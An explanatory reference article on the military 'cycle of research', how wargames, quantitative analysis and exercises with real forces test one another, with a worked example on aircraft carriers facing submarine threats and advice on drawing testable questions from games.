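# The cycle of research: how wargames, field exercises and quantitative analysis test one another

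## What the cycle of research is and what each method contributes

The cycle of research is a way of studying military problems that links wargames, quantitative analysis, and exercises with real forces. Each method supplies questions or data to the other two. Peter Perla and Darryl Branting set out the idea for the US Navy in 1986, and defence analysts in the United States and NATO still use it. Perla (1951–2024) spent 47 years at the research centre CNA, formerly the Center for Naval Analyses.

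The idea of a cycle of research starts from a limit of wargames. A game shows only what some people decided in an invented situation, so evidence from outside the game is needed to show whether its result holds. Bartels (2017), in *Adding Shots on Target*, describes games at the research organisation RAND on the defence of the Baltic states. Players repeatedly realised that the Baltic capitals lie very close to the Russian border, and that defending forces would have to be in place beforehand to stand a chance. A finding like that depends on the rates of movement and weapon performance that designers write into the rules. Bartels adds that the players are often not the people who would decide in reality, that the scenario leaves out parts of the world, and that layers of bureaucracy disappear. Any of these simplifications could have produced the result. In *Wargaming Approaches for Varied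 Warfighting Functions* (2026), a podcast from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), the game designer Akar Bharadvaj says that nobody can infer from the ending of one game that the same thing will happen in real life.

### The methods

Perla and Branting wrote *Wargames, Exercises, and Analysis* (1986) for a Navy that used all three methods heavily but, in their view, too often treated them as separate or even competing. They define a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare without actual forces, in which players representing the opposing sides make decisions that affect the flow of events and are in turn affected by it.

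Adjudication is the way a game settles what follows from a player's decision. Rachel McVicker, another designer at IDA, explains how this can work for a missile strike. Analysts run a detailed model before the game, and the designers turn its output into a table that shows the probability of each possible result. During play, somebody rolls dice, the table gives the damage, and the players continue from there.

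Perla later loosened the definition. The 2022 version, which Roennfeldt (2022) quotes in *Foreword to the Special Issue on Military Exercises and Wargaming*, requires only that people make decisions in an artificial environment of competition or conflict, see how their decisions affect it, and react. It drops the ban on real forces and the requirement that players represent opposing sides, but keeps the loop from decision to consequence to new decision.

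A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based game in which participants in assigned roles respond to a scripted crisis, usually over a few hours. Crisis games about AI commonly take this form. No forces move, so it belongs with the games, and this report uses "exercise" on its own only for the kind with real forces. Jux and Morris (2026), in *Wargaming the Complex Battlespace*, contrast games built on probabilities, data and structured adjudication with games that rest mainly on facilitated discussion and expert judgement. Tabletop exercises are at the discussion end of that range. If the script fixes the next event whatever the participants choose, there is no loop between decisions and events, and the tabletop exercise is hardly a wargame by either of Perla's definitions.

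Perla and Branting define an exercise as any activity in which actual military forces operate in a simulated hostile environment. Ships and aircraft manoeuvre in real time and fire real or simulated weapons at an "enemy" that is often another American unit. (Outside the armed forces, emergency or response teams take the place of military forces.) The line between exercises and games is not perfectly sharp. In a command post exercise, a headquarters staff works through a problem while the fleet mostly stays in port. Perla and Branting thought such events often resembled one-player games. By 2005, Perla had moved some way from this view. *Gaming the GIG* (Perla, Lopez and colleagues, 2005), a briefing for the Pentagon's modelling office, counts a headquarters staff as actual forces "of some sort".

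In analysis, also called operations research, analysts build a mathematical model of a physical process, measure its inputs, and vary them to see what changes. Perla and Branting take their definition from Philip Morse and George Kimball, two founders of the field, who described it as a scientific method of giving decision makers "a quantitative basis for decisions". Campaign analysis is the variety closest to a wargame. Analysts set out a sequence of events, often just a series of engagements, and calculate the expected outcome of each. Where one side does badly, they change its strategy or tactics, discard the old sequence and calculate again. They stop when both sides seem to be using nearly the best strategies available, and take the expected losses as the result.

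Wargames and campaign analysis can use the same mathematics and still treat chance in opposite ways. Suppose four missiles each have an even chance of hitting. An expected-value model records two hits and moves on to the next engagement. In a game with dice, all four miss about once in sixteen plays, and the commander who was counting on two hits has to decide what to do. Perla and Branting say there are no Chancellorsvilles in campaign analysis, referring to the 1863 battle in which Robert E. Lee divided a smaller army in front of a larger one and won.

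The table shows their comparison. They compared games with exercises and, separately, campaign analysis with games, so a dash means they gave no entry for that method on that point.

| | Wargame | Campaign analysis | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of study | How people decide, and why | Physical quantities and processes | How real forces carry out decisions |
| Cost | Relatively low | — | High |
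| Time scale | Adjustable, faster or slower than reality | — | Real time |
| Participants | Mainly officers, with some civilians; seldom the highest ranks | Mainly civilians, with military advice | Military; seldom the highest ranks |
| Treatment of chance | Usually random outcomes | Usually expected values | — |
| Kind of result | Qualitative assessment of decisions | Numbers on feasibility and critical physical factors | Numbers on performance |

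According to Perla and Branting, an exercise costs several orders of magnitude more than a game on the same subject. A game occupies a few dozen officers, technicians, umpires and analysts for a few days, and a handful of people spend some months on preparation and follow-up. A major exercise occupies thousands of people, with their ships and aircraft, for up to several weeks. This difference alone explains why organisations hold many games and test few of them at sea.

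Each method also loses something. Analysts tend to discard whatever they cannot reproduce or predict, often starting with human behaviour. Their mathematics may be objective, but people use judgement to choose the models, assumptions and values. A wargame includes human behaviour, but nobody can replay it with only one factor changed, because the same players know more the second time and new players bring different knowledge. An exercise uses real ships at sea, but safety rules, the limits of the training area and the need to train crews restrict what commanders may do. The 2005 briefing gives the example of the "hard deck" at the Navy's Top Gun school, an altitude below which pilots in mock air combat may not fly.

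Kass, who spent 25 years on military field tests and experiments, reaches much the same view from the theory of experimental design in *A Framework for Understanding Experiments*. Kass sets four requirements for a valid experiment with new equipment. The unit must be able to use it, any change must be detectable above the noise, the experimenter must be able to tell what caused the change, and the result must carry over to real operations. If a unit tests old sensors on one day and new ones on the next, the operators may find more targets on the second day because of the sensors or because they have had a day's practice. Tighter control would identify the cause but make the trial less like war. Kass concludes that no single experiment can satisfy all four requirements. A simulation that runs without human intervention is good at detecting a change and isolating its cause, but critics doubt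 that it applies to real operations. A field experiment comes closest to real operations, but it seldom allows repeated trials, and the new equipment often fails to work. A wargame can reveal large differences in outcome between two strategies, but so much else changes from one play to the next that the cause stays unclear.

Kass identifies which fault each method has, and therefore which other method can make up for it. This makes the argument stronger than the familiar advice that, since every method has faults, researchers should use several.

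### What passes between them

CNA's *The Cycle of Research* (2021), a one-page diagram, describes each link in a phrase, and the 1986 memorandum explains most of the links in more detail.

Games give analysts reasons to re-examine the assumptions in their models. Players facing a live opponent may refuse to do what the analysts assumed they would, or a civilian playing a minister may impose a political limit that the model left out. Games also give exercises ideas for operations, which the diagram calls recommendations that can be exercised. CNA's *Wargaming is just one part of the solution* (2019) mentions one such project, in which CNA analysts were to use the results of a CNA game to study the conduct of a fleet exercise.

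Analysis in turn gives a wargame its estimates of physical events, such as the chance that a sonar detects a submarine or that a weapon then hits it. These estimates come from models like those behind McVicker's dice tables. Perla and Branting warn that without this groundwork players' decisions become too abstract, and designers end up assuming the effects of those decisions instead of assessing them. Model results, the product of analysis, are thus an input to a game. Analysis also suggests what is worth trying with real forces and what to watch during the exercise. Kass recommends simulating an exercise beforehand, partly so that observers know which moments are likely to be critical.

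Exercises produce measurements that can replace or contradict a model's assumptions, such as an assumed speed of execution or share of equipment in working order. They also reveal practical limits that can be built into games, since a manoeuvre that a player ordered in one sentence may turn out to be hard to perform. However, Perla and Branting quote an earlier naval writer, Frederick Thompson, who knew of no accurate way to correct exercise data for the artificial conditions in which crews produce them. Even so, Perla and colleagues thought in 2005 that analysts probably used such data to calibrate their models less often than they should.

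The cycle need not start with a game. The memorandum's example, on whether aircraft carriers can operate where submarines threaten them, starts with analysis, then moves to a game and then to an exercise. Bartels describes a RAND team that began with a game-theoretic model of how a conflict in space might escalate. Before paying for a program to run thousands of cases, the team designed a short manual game for subject-matter experts to test whether people behaved as the model predicted. Players did act more aggressively when they felt at a disadvantage, as predicted. They also took some actions purely to signal their intentions, which the model did not include, so the team added signalling to it. A cycle can also start with an exercise. Perla and Branting expected exercises to produce new topics for games and analysis, as happens when a procedure that looked sound on paper fails at sea.

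### How the idea developed

In the 1980s Perla observed and analysed the Global War Games, a series held at Newport, Rhode Island. According to CNA, his book *The Art of Wargaming* (1990) grew out of the reports from this work. His memorandum with Branting, dated February 1986, was the third paper in a CNA series meant to help the Navy's game designers, players and decision makers use wargames better. *War Games, Analyses, and Exercises*, Perla's article for the *Naval War College Review*, opens in almost the same words as the memorandum.

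Accounts of the idea usually date it to the book. Perla, Ewell and colleagues (2019), in *Rolling the Iron Dice*, say it was first proposed there, and Perla wrote in 2022 that it was about thirty years old. The idea is a few years older than that, since the last page of the earlier memorandum already refers to weaving the three methods together "in this cycle of research".

The book added evidence from outside the three methods. In the 1986 version, every source of knowledge is a simulation of some kind. Perla and Branting recognised this problem, noting that many modern weapons had seen little use in combat, so the models and judgements that settle engagements in all three methods rested on few hard data. If the methods share an untested assumption, they can agree and still all be wrong. The 2005 briefing, which adapts its discussion from the book, joins the three methods to historical research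 and reconstructions of past events. The version of the book's diagram that Jux and Morris print includes real operations as a fourth element. History and operations are the only parts of the enlarged cycle that include actual combat.

Bartels reports that in the 2010s Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work and General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, challenged wargamers to build a cycle of research on future conflict. Perla first had research games in mind, but came to think that the same combination of methods should also shape the education of officers and civilian officials, as a "Cycle of Learning" (*Wargaming and The Cycle of Research and Learning*, 2022). Jux and Morris explain that the players in a research game are an input, because their decisions are the data, while in an educational game the players' experience is the product. Extending the cycle to education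 is reasonable, but it makes the cycle harder to observe, since a change in how an officer thinks leaves less evidence than a change in a model.

Ambler, Nix and Reese (2026) write in *Five Wargames Every Force Design Process Needs* that most people outside wargaming have never heard of the cycle of research, although many know the "campaigns of learning" that the American services use to develop future forces, which apply similar principles. Jux and Morris complain that NATO's targeting community treats wargames mainly as training events rather than as a repeatable method of research.

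### What counts as a full cycle

Perla and Branting describe a process that goes on indefinitely and, as they say themselves, has "no magic formula". That suits a general recommendation. It is less help to somebody who wants to know whether a particular organisation has done what it recommends. The four tests below are this reference's own working criteria, and neither Perla nor the Navy laid them down. A full cycle passes all of them:

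1. One can trace the question to a particular game.
2. The test of it could have gone against what the game suggested.
3. Somebody recorded the result where others can find it.
4. A later game, model or plan changed because of the result.

Tracing a question back to its game is useful because planners can then retrace their steps, as Ambler and colleagues want, and find a fallacy from an early game before it becomes part of the requirements for new equipment. A cycle that began with a model or an exercise can still qualify if a game supplied a question at some point.

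The second test excludes demonstrations, because if the script of an exercise guarantees that a new concept succeeds, the success is not evidence for the concept. This requirement fits the original idea. When Jon Compton of the Office of the Secretary of Defense described a project that used models to "validate or falsify game assumptions", Perla and colleagues replied in 2019 that this was precisely what the cycle of research had meant.

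Secrecy complicates the third. The 1986 memorandum lists two secret documents among its references, and one of them, *Sea War 85*, a study of an Atlantic campaign, is its main source on how campaign analysis works. A classified archive is enough to pass if the next team of analysts can open it. Outsiders cannot confirm that such an archive exists or what it contains, so for them the cycle remains unproven.

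The fourth test is difficult to apply because a plan may change after an exercise for reasons of budget or personality. The record therefore has to show that the exercise led to the change. A result that supports the game can count as well as one that overturns it, if a measured value replaces a guess in the model or if planners adopt a concept they had been holding back.

RAND's space game was one productive link of the cycle, but it fell short of this standard. The players' signalling led the team to change the model. By Bartels's account, the team knew that signalling belonged there as soon as they heard it, and she describes no step at which outside evidence could have contradicted them.

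A series of similar games has a related weakness. The Marine Corps held twenty major wargames in two years to support its reorganisation plan, Force Design 2030. Ambler and colleagues would like the whole Defense Department to adopt a sequence of five, running from whether a problem exists to the choice of equipment, but they say that games alone are an insufficient basis for designing a force. They adopt the term "proofing" from General David Berger, then commandant of the Marines, who used it for wargaming combined with experiments and other forms of analysis. Repeating a game is useful because a result that recurs with different players and different dice is probably not a fluke. Bartels uses the term exploratory for questions about whether a result recurs with other actors or in other settings, and confirmatory for questions about whether it holds in the real world. More plays under the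 same rules cannot answer confirmatory questions, because any errors in the rules affect every play. Rear Admiral Ernest King recognised this problem in 1935, when he observed that the Navy's game rules for aircraft reflected opinion as much as experience.

A report that ends in recommendations does not complete a cycle either, however many officials read it. A recommendation states what the organisers of a game believe after watching it. In CNA's diagram, recommendations are among the things that pass from games to exercises, so they still have to be tested.

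## A worked example: can aircraft carriers operate where submarines threaten them?

Perla and Branting end their memorandum by asking whether aircraft carriers and their escorts could operate usefully in a particular region if a particular type of Soviet submarine opposed them, a question of great interest to the Navy in 1986. They sketch in about a page what analysis, a game and an exercise would each add to the answer, but give no numbers. Except where a named source supplies them, the numbers below are invented for illustration and describe no real ship or weapon.

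### Analysis: three layers and four submarines

Analysts first choose a measure of effectiveness, the number they will use to judge success. Perla and Branting suggest using the chance that the defenders kill an attacking submarine before it fires at a carrier. Suppose the submarine has to pass three layers of defence. Patrol aircraft hunt far out and have a 0.3 chance of sinking it. Destroyers and helicopters hunt closer in and have a 0.4 chance of sinking it if it gets past the aircraft. A last screen stays near the carriers and has a 0.5 chance of sinking it if it gets past the first two layers.

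A submarine fires only if all three layers miss it. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, so the defenders have a 0.79 chance of sinking it in time. If four submarines attack, and the fate of each is independent of the others, the chance of sinking all four in time is 0.79⁴, or about 0.39. The chance that at least one fires is therefore about 0.61. To reduce that to 0.1, the defenders would need a chance of about 0.974 of sinking each submarine in time.

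The same formula appears wherever a defence has to stop every attacker. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) uses it to calculate how reliable missile defences must be to stop every warhead.

The analysts can also change one input at a time to see which matters most. Adding 0.1 to the last screen's chance lowers the 0.61 to 0.52, but adding 0.1 to the aircraft's chance lowers it only to 0.55. If both improvements cost the same, the Navy should improve the last screen.

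A submarine that fires may still miss, so 0.61 is the chance of an attack, not of losing a carrier. Behrens (1963), in *Vulnerability of Strike Forces to Submarine Attack*, used the chance that a carrier survives for a given time in the area, which is closer to what an admiral might ask about. The model includes the chance that the submarine's weapons sink or severely damage the carrier, which Behrens set at 0.25 in one illustration and 0.6 in another. With those values, the invented 0.61 chance of an attack becomes a chance of about 0.19 or 0.42 that at least one attack succeeds.

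This step can easily dominate a result. *Coalition Contributions to Theater ASW Analysis Campaign* (Kline, 2023) describes a study of anti-submarine warfare (ASW) by three officers at the Naval Postgraduate School. They modelled barriers meant to keep submarines out of the Philippine Sea, and assumed that every submarine that got through sank at least one ship on each deployment. In their simulation, submarines sank a convoy of five supply ships within nine weeks. Kline warns against reading this as a prediction, because the model leaves out how hard it is for a submarine to find a convoy and get into position to attack.

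### Game: political leaders forbid the outermost layer

The game's designers turn the analysts' three chances into odds for the dice. Perla and Branting wanted both civilian decision makers and commanders at the table, partly to explore the rules of engagement the forces might have to fight under. In the invented game, players acting as political leaders forbid the use of the outermost layer. They might fear, for instance, that patrol aircraft would attack submarines near a neutral coast before anyone had fired at the carriers.

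The commanders now have two layers of defence. The chance that both miss a given submarine is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the defenders' chance of stopping each submarine falls from 0.79 to 0.70. The chance that at least one of the four submarines fires rises from 0.61 to about 0.76 (1 − 0.70⁴).

The analysts could have done this calculation at the start, but they had no reason to because they had assumed that the Navy would be free to use all its forces. The players' ban on the patrols gave them a reason, but the game does not show how likely real leaders would be to impose one. Other players might have allowed the patrols, or allowed them only after the first attack.

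In Kline's project, the officers had calculated that a submarine had a 54 to 62 percent chance of surviving the barriers, and the designers of a wargame at Yokosuka in June 2023 used the study's results to adjudicate searches. American, Japanese and Australian players took part. According to the unclassified summary, the allies' ships and aircraft should be able to communicate directly with one another, instead of only through a central command. Basing them in one another's countries would also give them more time on patrol, if national policies permitted it. The search equations could not have produced either finding because they did not include communications or basing rights. Kline reports no exercise that tested these findings.

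### Exercise: five successes in twenty trials

In the invented case, the ban makes the second layer the first obstacle a submarine meets, so the Navy tests that layer at sea. Destroyers and helicopters hunt an American submarine that plays the enemy, and they succeed in 5 of 20 trials. The estimated chance that the second layer stops a submarine falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The defenders' chance of stopping each submarine becomes 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, and the chance that at least one of four submarines fires rises to about 0.85.

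Twenty trials leave a good deal of room for luck. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which true chances are reasonably compatible with an observed share of successes. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the American standards institute's handbook of statistics, gives the formula. For a share p of successes in n trials, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

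where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.25 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.47. It still contains 0.4, so the exercise has not refuted the old figure. If the true chance were 0.4, crews would have five or fewer successes in about one series of twenty in eight.

By the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, the Navy would need about 78 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the probability of success from 0.4 to 0.25, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 20 trials, only three successes or fewer would have ruled out 0.4. Even if the true probability had dropped to 0.25, the crews would have had so few successes less than a quarter of the time. The exercise was therefore a weak test of the analysts' figure, although it could have contradicted it, as a full cycle requires.

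A large exercise would not easily supply the missing trials. Thompson (1982), in *Did We Learn Anything From That Exercise?*, notes that a whole exercise may yield only one or two trials of a tactic. Pooling several exercises would provide more. Under the U.S. Navy instruction *Ship Anti-Submarine Warfare Readiness/Effectiveness Measuring Program* (2012), staff enter the validated data from each exercise in a common database, and analysts periodically look for trends across exercises. Thompson points out that such comparisons are difficult because the forces, the geography and the simulated enemy change from one exercise to the next.

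The Navy would also want to know why the other fifteen trials failed. Thompson complains that analysts seldom distinguished a bad tactic from a good one that crews had carried out clumsily or used in the wrong situation. Training might restore the 0.4 if the crews were slow, but it would do little if their sonar could not detect the submarine.

Even a carefully measured probability may not hold in combat. Wilkening puts the chance that a Patriot interceptor destroyed its target in the 1991 Gulf War at 0.09 to 0.25, possibly lower. That is far below earlier estimates, and a steeper drop than one from 0.4 to 0.25. Iraq's badly built missiles swerved by accident and shed fragments that acted as decoys.

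### The next game: would commanders still send the carriers?

The designers now replace the single figure of 0.4 with a range from 0.11 to 0.47. The chance that at least one of four submarines fires is 0.90 at the lower end of the range and 0.71 at the upper end. The designers ask the players whether they would still send the carriers.

One way to use the range is to give some groups of commanders the low figure and others the high one. If both sets of groups send the carriers, or both keep them back, there is little reason to pay for another 58 trials to inform this decision. If only the groups given the high figure send the carriers, better measurement could be worth its cost.

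The players may also look for a way to avoid the choice. Based on Behrens's model, one option is to clear the area of submarines before the carriers enter. When the defenders destroy submarines quickly, nearly all the danger in the model comes in the first 24 hours, so delaying the carriers might help a great deal. The players would have to decide whether there is time to delay. Leaders who have forbidden the outermost layer may also forbid an early hunt for submarines.

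| Step | New information | Chance of sinking one submarine before it fires | Chance that at least one of four fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Three layers, with chances 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Game | Political leaders forbid the outermost layer | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Exercise | The second layer succeeds in 5 of 20 trials | 0.625 (range 0.56 to 0.73) | 0.85 (range 0.71 to 0.90) |

Without the analysis, nobody would have known how quickly the risk grows from tolerable with one submarine to serious with four. The ban came from argument among the wargame's players, and neither a model nor a trial at sea would have produced it. Only the exercise provided evidence on whether crews could do what the analysts had assumed.

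Perla and Branting thought that a political decision could sometimes matter more than the range of a sonar. Here the ban adds 0.15 to the risk, and the new estimate for the second layer adds 0.09. Reversing the order of the changes still leaves the ban with the larger effect. This result depends on the invented figures, however. If the second layer's true chance were 0.11, the two effects would be nearly equal.

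### Untested assumptions: independence and fixed chances

All the figures in the table come from multiplying probabilities. This is correct only if a submarine is equally likely to escape whether or not the previous one did, and a layer is equally likely to miss whether or not the layer in front of it did. No step in the example tested either assumption.

Frosch's *A Spatial Configuration Effect on the Probability of Detection* shows that multiplying the targets' separate chances of escape can give the wrong chance that they all escape, even in a very simple case. A detector lands at random in one of six boxes in a row and stays there. Each target enters one of the four middle boxes at random, and the detector finds any target in its own box or a neighbouring one. Each target has an even chance of escaping, so multiplication gives a 6/24 chance that two targets both escape. Counting every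 case gives 7/24, because a detector that is badly placed for one target is probably badly placed for the other. With twenty targets, the chance that all escape is still small, but it is about 1,100 times what multiplication gives.

The layers may also fail together. Wilkening uses the term "common mode failure" for a fault that affects every shot at a target, and points out that firing more interceptors cannot fix it. Similarly, a submarine too quiet for the Navy's sonar might get past all three layers.

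Weather could produce both kinds of dependence at once. Suppose that sound carries well on half of all days, and the three layers then succeed with chances 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. On the other days their chances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the averages are still 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The chance that at least one of four submarines fires is 0.22 on a good day and 0.94 on a bad one. The average of these is 0.58, so close to the original 0.61 that an analyst who checked only this figure would notice almost no change. Yet the chance that all four fire has risen from about 1 in 500 to about 1 in 30. A commander who could choose the day would also face a quite different decision.

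A similar problem arises in estimating the chance of detection over time. Hurley (1983), in *An Overview of Acoustic Detection Analysis*, imagines a floating listening device with a 0.3 chance of detecting a stationary submarine at a given moment. If the chance varies because of waves, the device gets a new opportunity every few seconds and will almost certainly detect the submarine eventually. If it varies because some devices are in poor condition, a device that fails at first will keep failing, and the chance stays at 0.3 however long the submarine remains.

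A common shortcut was to average the answers for complete independence and complete dependence. If either all four submarines in the example fired or none did, the chance that any fired would be 0.21. Averaging this with 0.61, the answer for complete independence, gives 0.41. Hurley complained that analysts often took such settings from tradition and that far too little work compared the results with real data.

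The example also keeps each layer's chance fixed throughout the battle, although a destroyer sunk by the first submarine cannot hunt the fourth. Behrens similarly assumed a constant average search rate, ignoring losses among the searchers. In Behrens's calculations, likely changes in search effort altered a carrier's chance of surviving the first day by only about ten percent, which is somewhat reassuring about search effort, although the figure comes from the model itself.

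The Wilson interval makes the same two assumptions, that the twenty trials are independent and that the chance of success is fixed. If the crews ran all twenty in one week and one stretch of water, the range from 0.11 to 0.47 is probably too narrow. To learn more, the Navy would have to send submarines against both remaining layers on different days and in different waters, and record how often both layers missed the same submarine.

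## Planning a series of games and drawing testable questions from them

In the carrier example, the political players' ban on patrol aircraft gave the analysts something they could calculate at once. Most games produce vaguer findings, which someone has to turn into testable questions. Bartels breaks this work into five steps. Designers and sponsors plan the follow-up before the game, look for topics in the moments that surprised people, turn those topics into specific questions, choose a method to suit each question, and change as little as possible from one round of research to the next.

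### Planning and paying for the follow-up

The sponsor is the official or organisation that commissions a game and is responsible for the decision it should inform. If the sponsor's contract covers only one game and a report, no money is left to test the game's findings. Bartels therefore wants contracts and budgets that allow for short exploratory tasks or follow-on work, even when nobody can yet name the method. Sometimes the follow-on work can be planned fairly exactly. For example, an office that needs new technology for a tactical problem might run a game to pick likely candidates and reserve funds to model the best of them.

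Designers also need to know what other research is under way. The US Navy coordinates wargames, studies, experiments, exercises and modelling through a programme called the AMP. The president of the U.S. Naval War College leads its wargaming branch. Designers could learn from such a programme which fleet exercise next year has room for one of their questions.

The sponsor's question largely determines what a game can produce. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad questions tend to produce areas for later analysis, while focused questions tend to produce more specific hypotheses. A sponsor who starts with a broad question will therefore probably have to fund a second round before anything is ready to test.

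Sponsors also combine several questions into one. In *Craft of Wargaming*, a set of course slides, Appleget, Burks and Cameron teach designers to search a sponsor's list of issues for "and", "or", commas and slashes. One of their sample issues concerns the opportunities or risks of indirect approaches that might deter a major war or make one more likely. The two "or"s make this four questions, and a player's decision that bears on one may provide no evidence about the other three.

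An analysis plan then connects each question to something that will happen during play. Appleget and Cameron (2019), in *Data Collection for Analysis*, say the plan should include at least the sponsor's objectives and issues, the data that would address them, and the point in the game at which those data should appear. The last item is easy to forget. If the sponsor wants to know when commanders would ask permission to attack a satellite, play has to continue until they have a reason to ask.

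OPAnalytics' *The Data Collection and Management Plan* shows how to divide an issue into sub-issues, then questions, then measures, and finally single items of data. In the carrier example, the issue is whether carriers can operate in the region, and one sub-issue is the rules of engagement. One question under it is whether political leaders would let patrol aircraft attack submarines near a neutral coast. The item of data is the players' written order and the turn in which they gave it.

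### Recording expectations and surprises

Bartels looks for topics in moments when a game departs from what somebody expected. This works only if people recorded their expectations beforehand, because afterwards it is easy to believe they saw the result coming. Before play starts, each designer and player can write down what they expect the other side to do first, what is most likely to stop their own side, and what would make them escalate. OPAnalytics recommends listing the main questions early in a project, and notes that team members may hold directly opposed views on them. Those disagreements are also worth recording, since the game is likely to surprise the people who hold one view or the other.

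During play, a recorder notes the turn on which each surprise occurred, who was surprised, what that person had expected and what happened instead. The right response depends on who was surprised. In RAND's space game, the designers had left something out of their model, which is a reason to change the model. In its Baltic games, the players had misjudged the distances. When players change their minds, somebody should first check that the map and rules behind the change were right.

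A surprise can also come from the way the designers drew the board. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) report in *Wargames as Data* that players of SIGNAL, their game about nuclear escalation, treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, even though the map carried no real names. A recorder who noted only that players distrusted the northern country might have mistaken an effect of the map's design for a finding about escalation.

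An analyst who looks only for surprises can miss a false belief that designers and players share, because the game will probably appear to confirm it. The analyst should therefore also pick one or two results that everyone expected and ask which assumptions they depend on.

### What makes a question testable

The resulting questions are either confirmatory (does the finding hold in the real world?) or exploratory (does it recur with other players, actors or settings?). In an early confirmatory study at RAND, *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, Averch and Lavin (1964) ran three manual games and compared how violence escalated in them with how it escalated in real crises. Another RAND team explored the roles of different organisations in cybersecurity, using games with players from different backgrounds and different incidents to see whether the same division of roles still fitted.

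Bartels warns that a team that mistakes exploratory results for confirmation may stop looking before it understands the problem, and that a team that treats a confirmatory question as open exploration tends to produce unfocused analysis.

A question of either kind is testable if it has four parts:

- **An actor.** "Players" is too vague, because the players may be retired officers standing in for a head of government.
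- **A condition.** The question has to state what the actor knows and faces at the time.
- **A measurable outcome.** Two observers working apart should be able to agree on whether it happened.
- **A result that would count against the finding.** The team has to write this down before the test, while nobody has a result to defend.

Findings from games lack the last part more often than the others. "Communication is vital in a crisis" is compatible with any outcome, because people can credit a good ending to good communication and blame a bad one on poor communication.

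### Signalling in RAND's space game

RAND's game on conflict in space shows how much work the conversion can take. The designers added signalling to their model only after the experts had used it in play.

According to *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming*, a computer model can represent escalation only through responses programmed into it in advance, whereas people in a game respond to the scenario as they see fit. The original model did not include signals, so even thousands of runs would not have produced one, and it took human players to expose the omission.

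Adding signalling to a model involves deciding what each side knows, as well as adding a move. A 2019 RAND dissertation used Gaming Investments in Space Technology (GIST), a RAND model of space conflict in which two states invest in satellites and weapons over 10 to 30 years and decide whether to attack. (Bartels does not name the model in her example, so it may have been a different one.) The dissertation kept the usual assumption of perfect information, under which each side knows what the other has, so a signal has little to convey. To make signalling matter, the designers would have to specify what each side is unsure of and how far a signal changes its mind. The experts' behaviour showed that people send signals, but the designers would need other evidence to set those values.

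The other side may not notice such signals. In *Testing the Effects of Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in a Crisis*, Kahan, Lawrence and colleagues (1987) ran two political-military games at RAND and found that players tended to focus on their own beliefs and ignore evidence about the other side's intentions. If commanders in a space crisis behave the same way, a model in which signals calm the crisis will be wrong, even though players do send them.

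The table replaces the vague finding that signalling matters in a space crisis with one question of each kind. The jamming incident is invented.

| Part | Exploratory question | Confirmatory question |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Teams of officers with experience of space operations, none of whom played before | Governments whose satellite signals another state has jammed |
| Condition | A rival jams one satellite for an hour and then stops. Half the teams, picked at random, face this; the rest face the same crisis without it | The jamming was brief and came during a political crisis |
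| Measurable outcome | Share of teams whose next written order includes an attack on a satellite | Whether officials' records from the time describe the jamming as a warning or as the start of an attack |
| Result that would count against the finding | Teams that faced the jamming attack at least as often as the others | In most cases officials saw the start of an attack, or no message at all |

The exploratory question needs a lot of teams. Suppose the designers expect the brief jamming to cut the share of teams that attack from 60% to 30%. They would need about 42 teams in each half, or 84 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Few manual games come near that number, but the Hoover Institution's *International Crisis Stability War Game* exceeded it. The game tested how cyber vulnerabilities in nuclear command systems affect a crisis, and its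 catalogue entry lists 580 players in 115 teams between 2017 and 2020.

That game reached such numbers because it was simple. It had two moves and no adjudication, and Reddie and colleagues explain that the adversary followed a script, so nothing a team did in the first round changed the second. A script makes the runs comparable, but it also means that teams never have to respond to the consequences of their own decisions. A scripted version of the space game could show how a team interprets one signal, but not what happens when two sides keep signalling to each other.

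The confirmatory question lacks cases because no war in space has occurred, so the RAND dissertation uses conflicts in other domains, including the air rivalry between Britain and Germany before the Second World War. Germany exaggerated its air power, probably to deter its rivals, and Britain responded by investing in air defence. The signal backfired, but this is only one case, and a display of strength over several years differs greatly from an hour of jamming. The case is therefore more useful as a warning to modellers than as a basis for estimates.

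In 2014 RAND began a model of space conflict. *Space Competition and the Dynamics of Conflict* (Triezenberg, Langeland and Downing, 2022) reports that the model's complexity made it harder to work out which conditions produced which patterns of behaviour, and suggests that future work combine a simpler model with existing research on strategic messaging. Krista Langeland, a member of the model's team, had already listed the value of messaging and deception among the model's strategic questions in a talk summarised in NSI's *Exploring Space Deterrence* (2019).

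### Choosing a method and limiting the changes

Bartels chooses the method for checking a game according to what analysts doubt about it. If they doubt that the result was typical, they can run a simulation under many conditions and look at the average and the extremes. If they doubt that a real government would behave as the players did, they can study its doctrine and past decisions. An exercise can show whether real forces could carry out a player's orders. Bartels also suggests consulting a larger group of experts, which is cheaper but a weaker check, since the new experts may share the assumptions of the old ones.

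Answering an exploratory question usually requires another game or study that differs in one respect. For example, designers might change only the opponent or only the players' force.

Reddie and colleagues choose which method to pair with a game based on what the designers gave up. They argue that designers have to trade off ease of analysis, realism and player engagement. A simple, scripted game is easy to analyse but provides little context, so it benefits most from data on real events, while a rich and absorbing game benefits more from a simulation or a survey. Their example is Island Intercept, a game about cyber operations in a crisis over Taiwan, in which players choose from cards that state the costs and benefits of each operation. Its designers play it repeatedly to prepare a survey experiment, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a short scenario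 and compare their answers.

Some projects alternate between methods several times. Bartels describes a RAND team that used a series of workshops and wargames to develop a model of crisis escalation on the Korean Peninsula. Bartels considers the final model far more credible than the first sketch, and it probably is, at least as a statement of what the participants believed.

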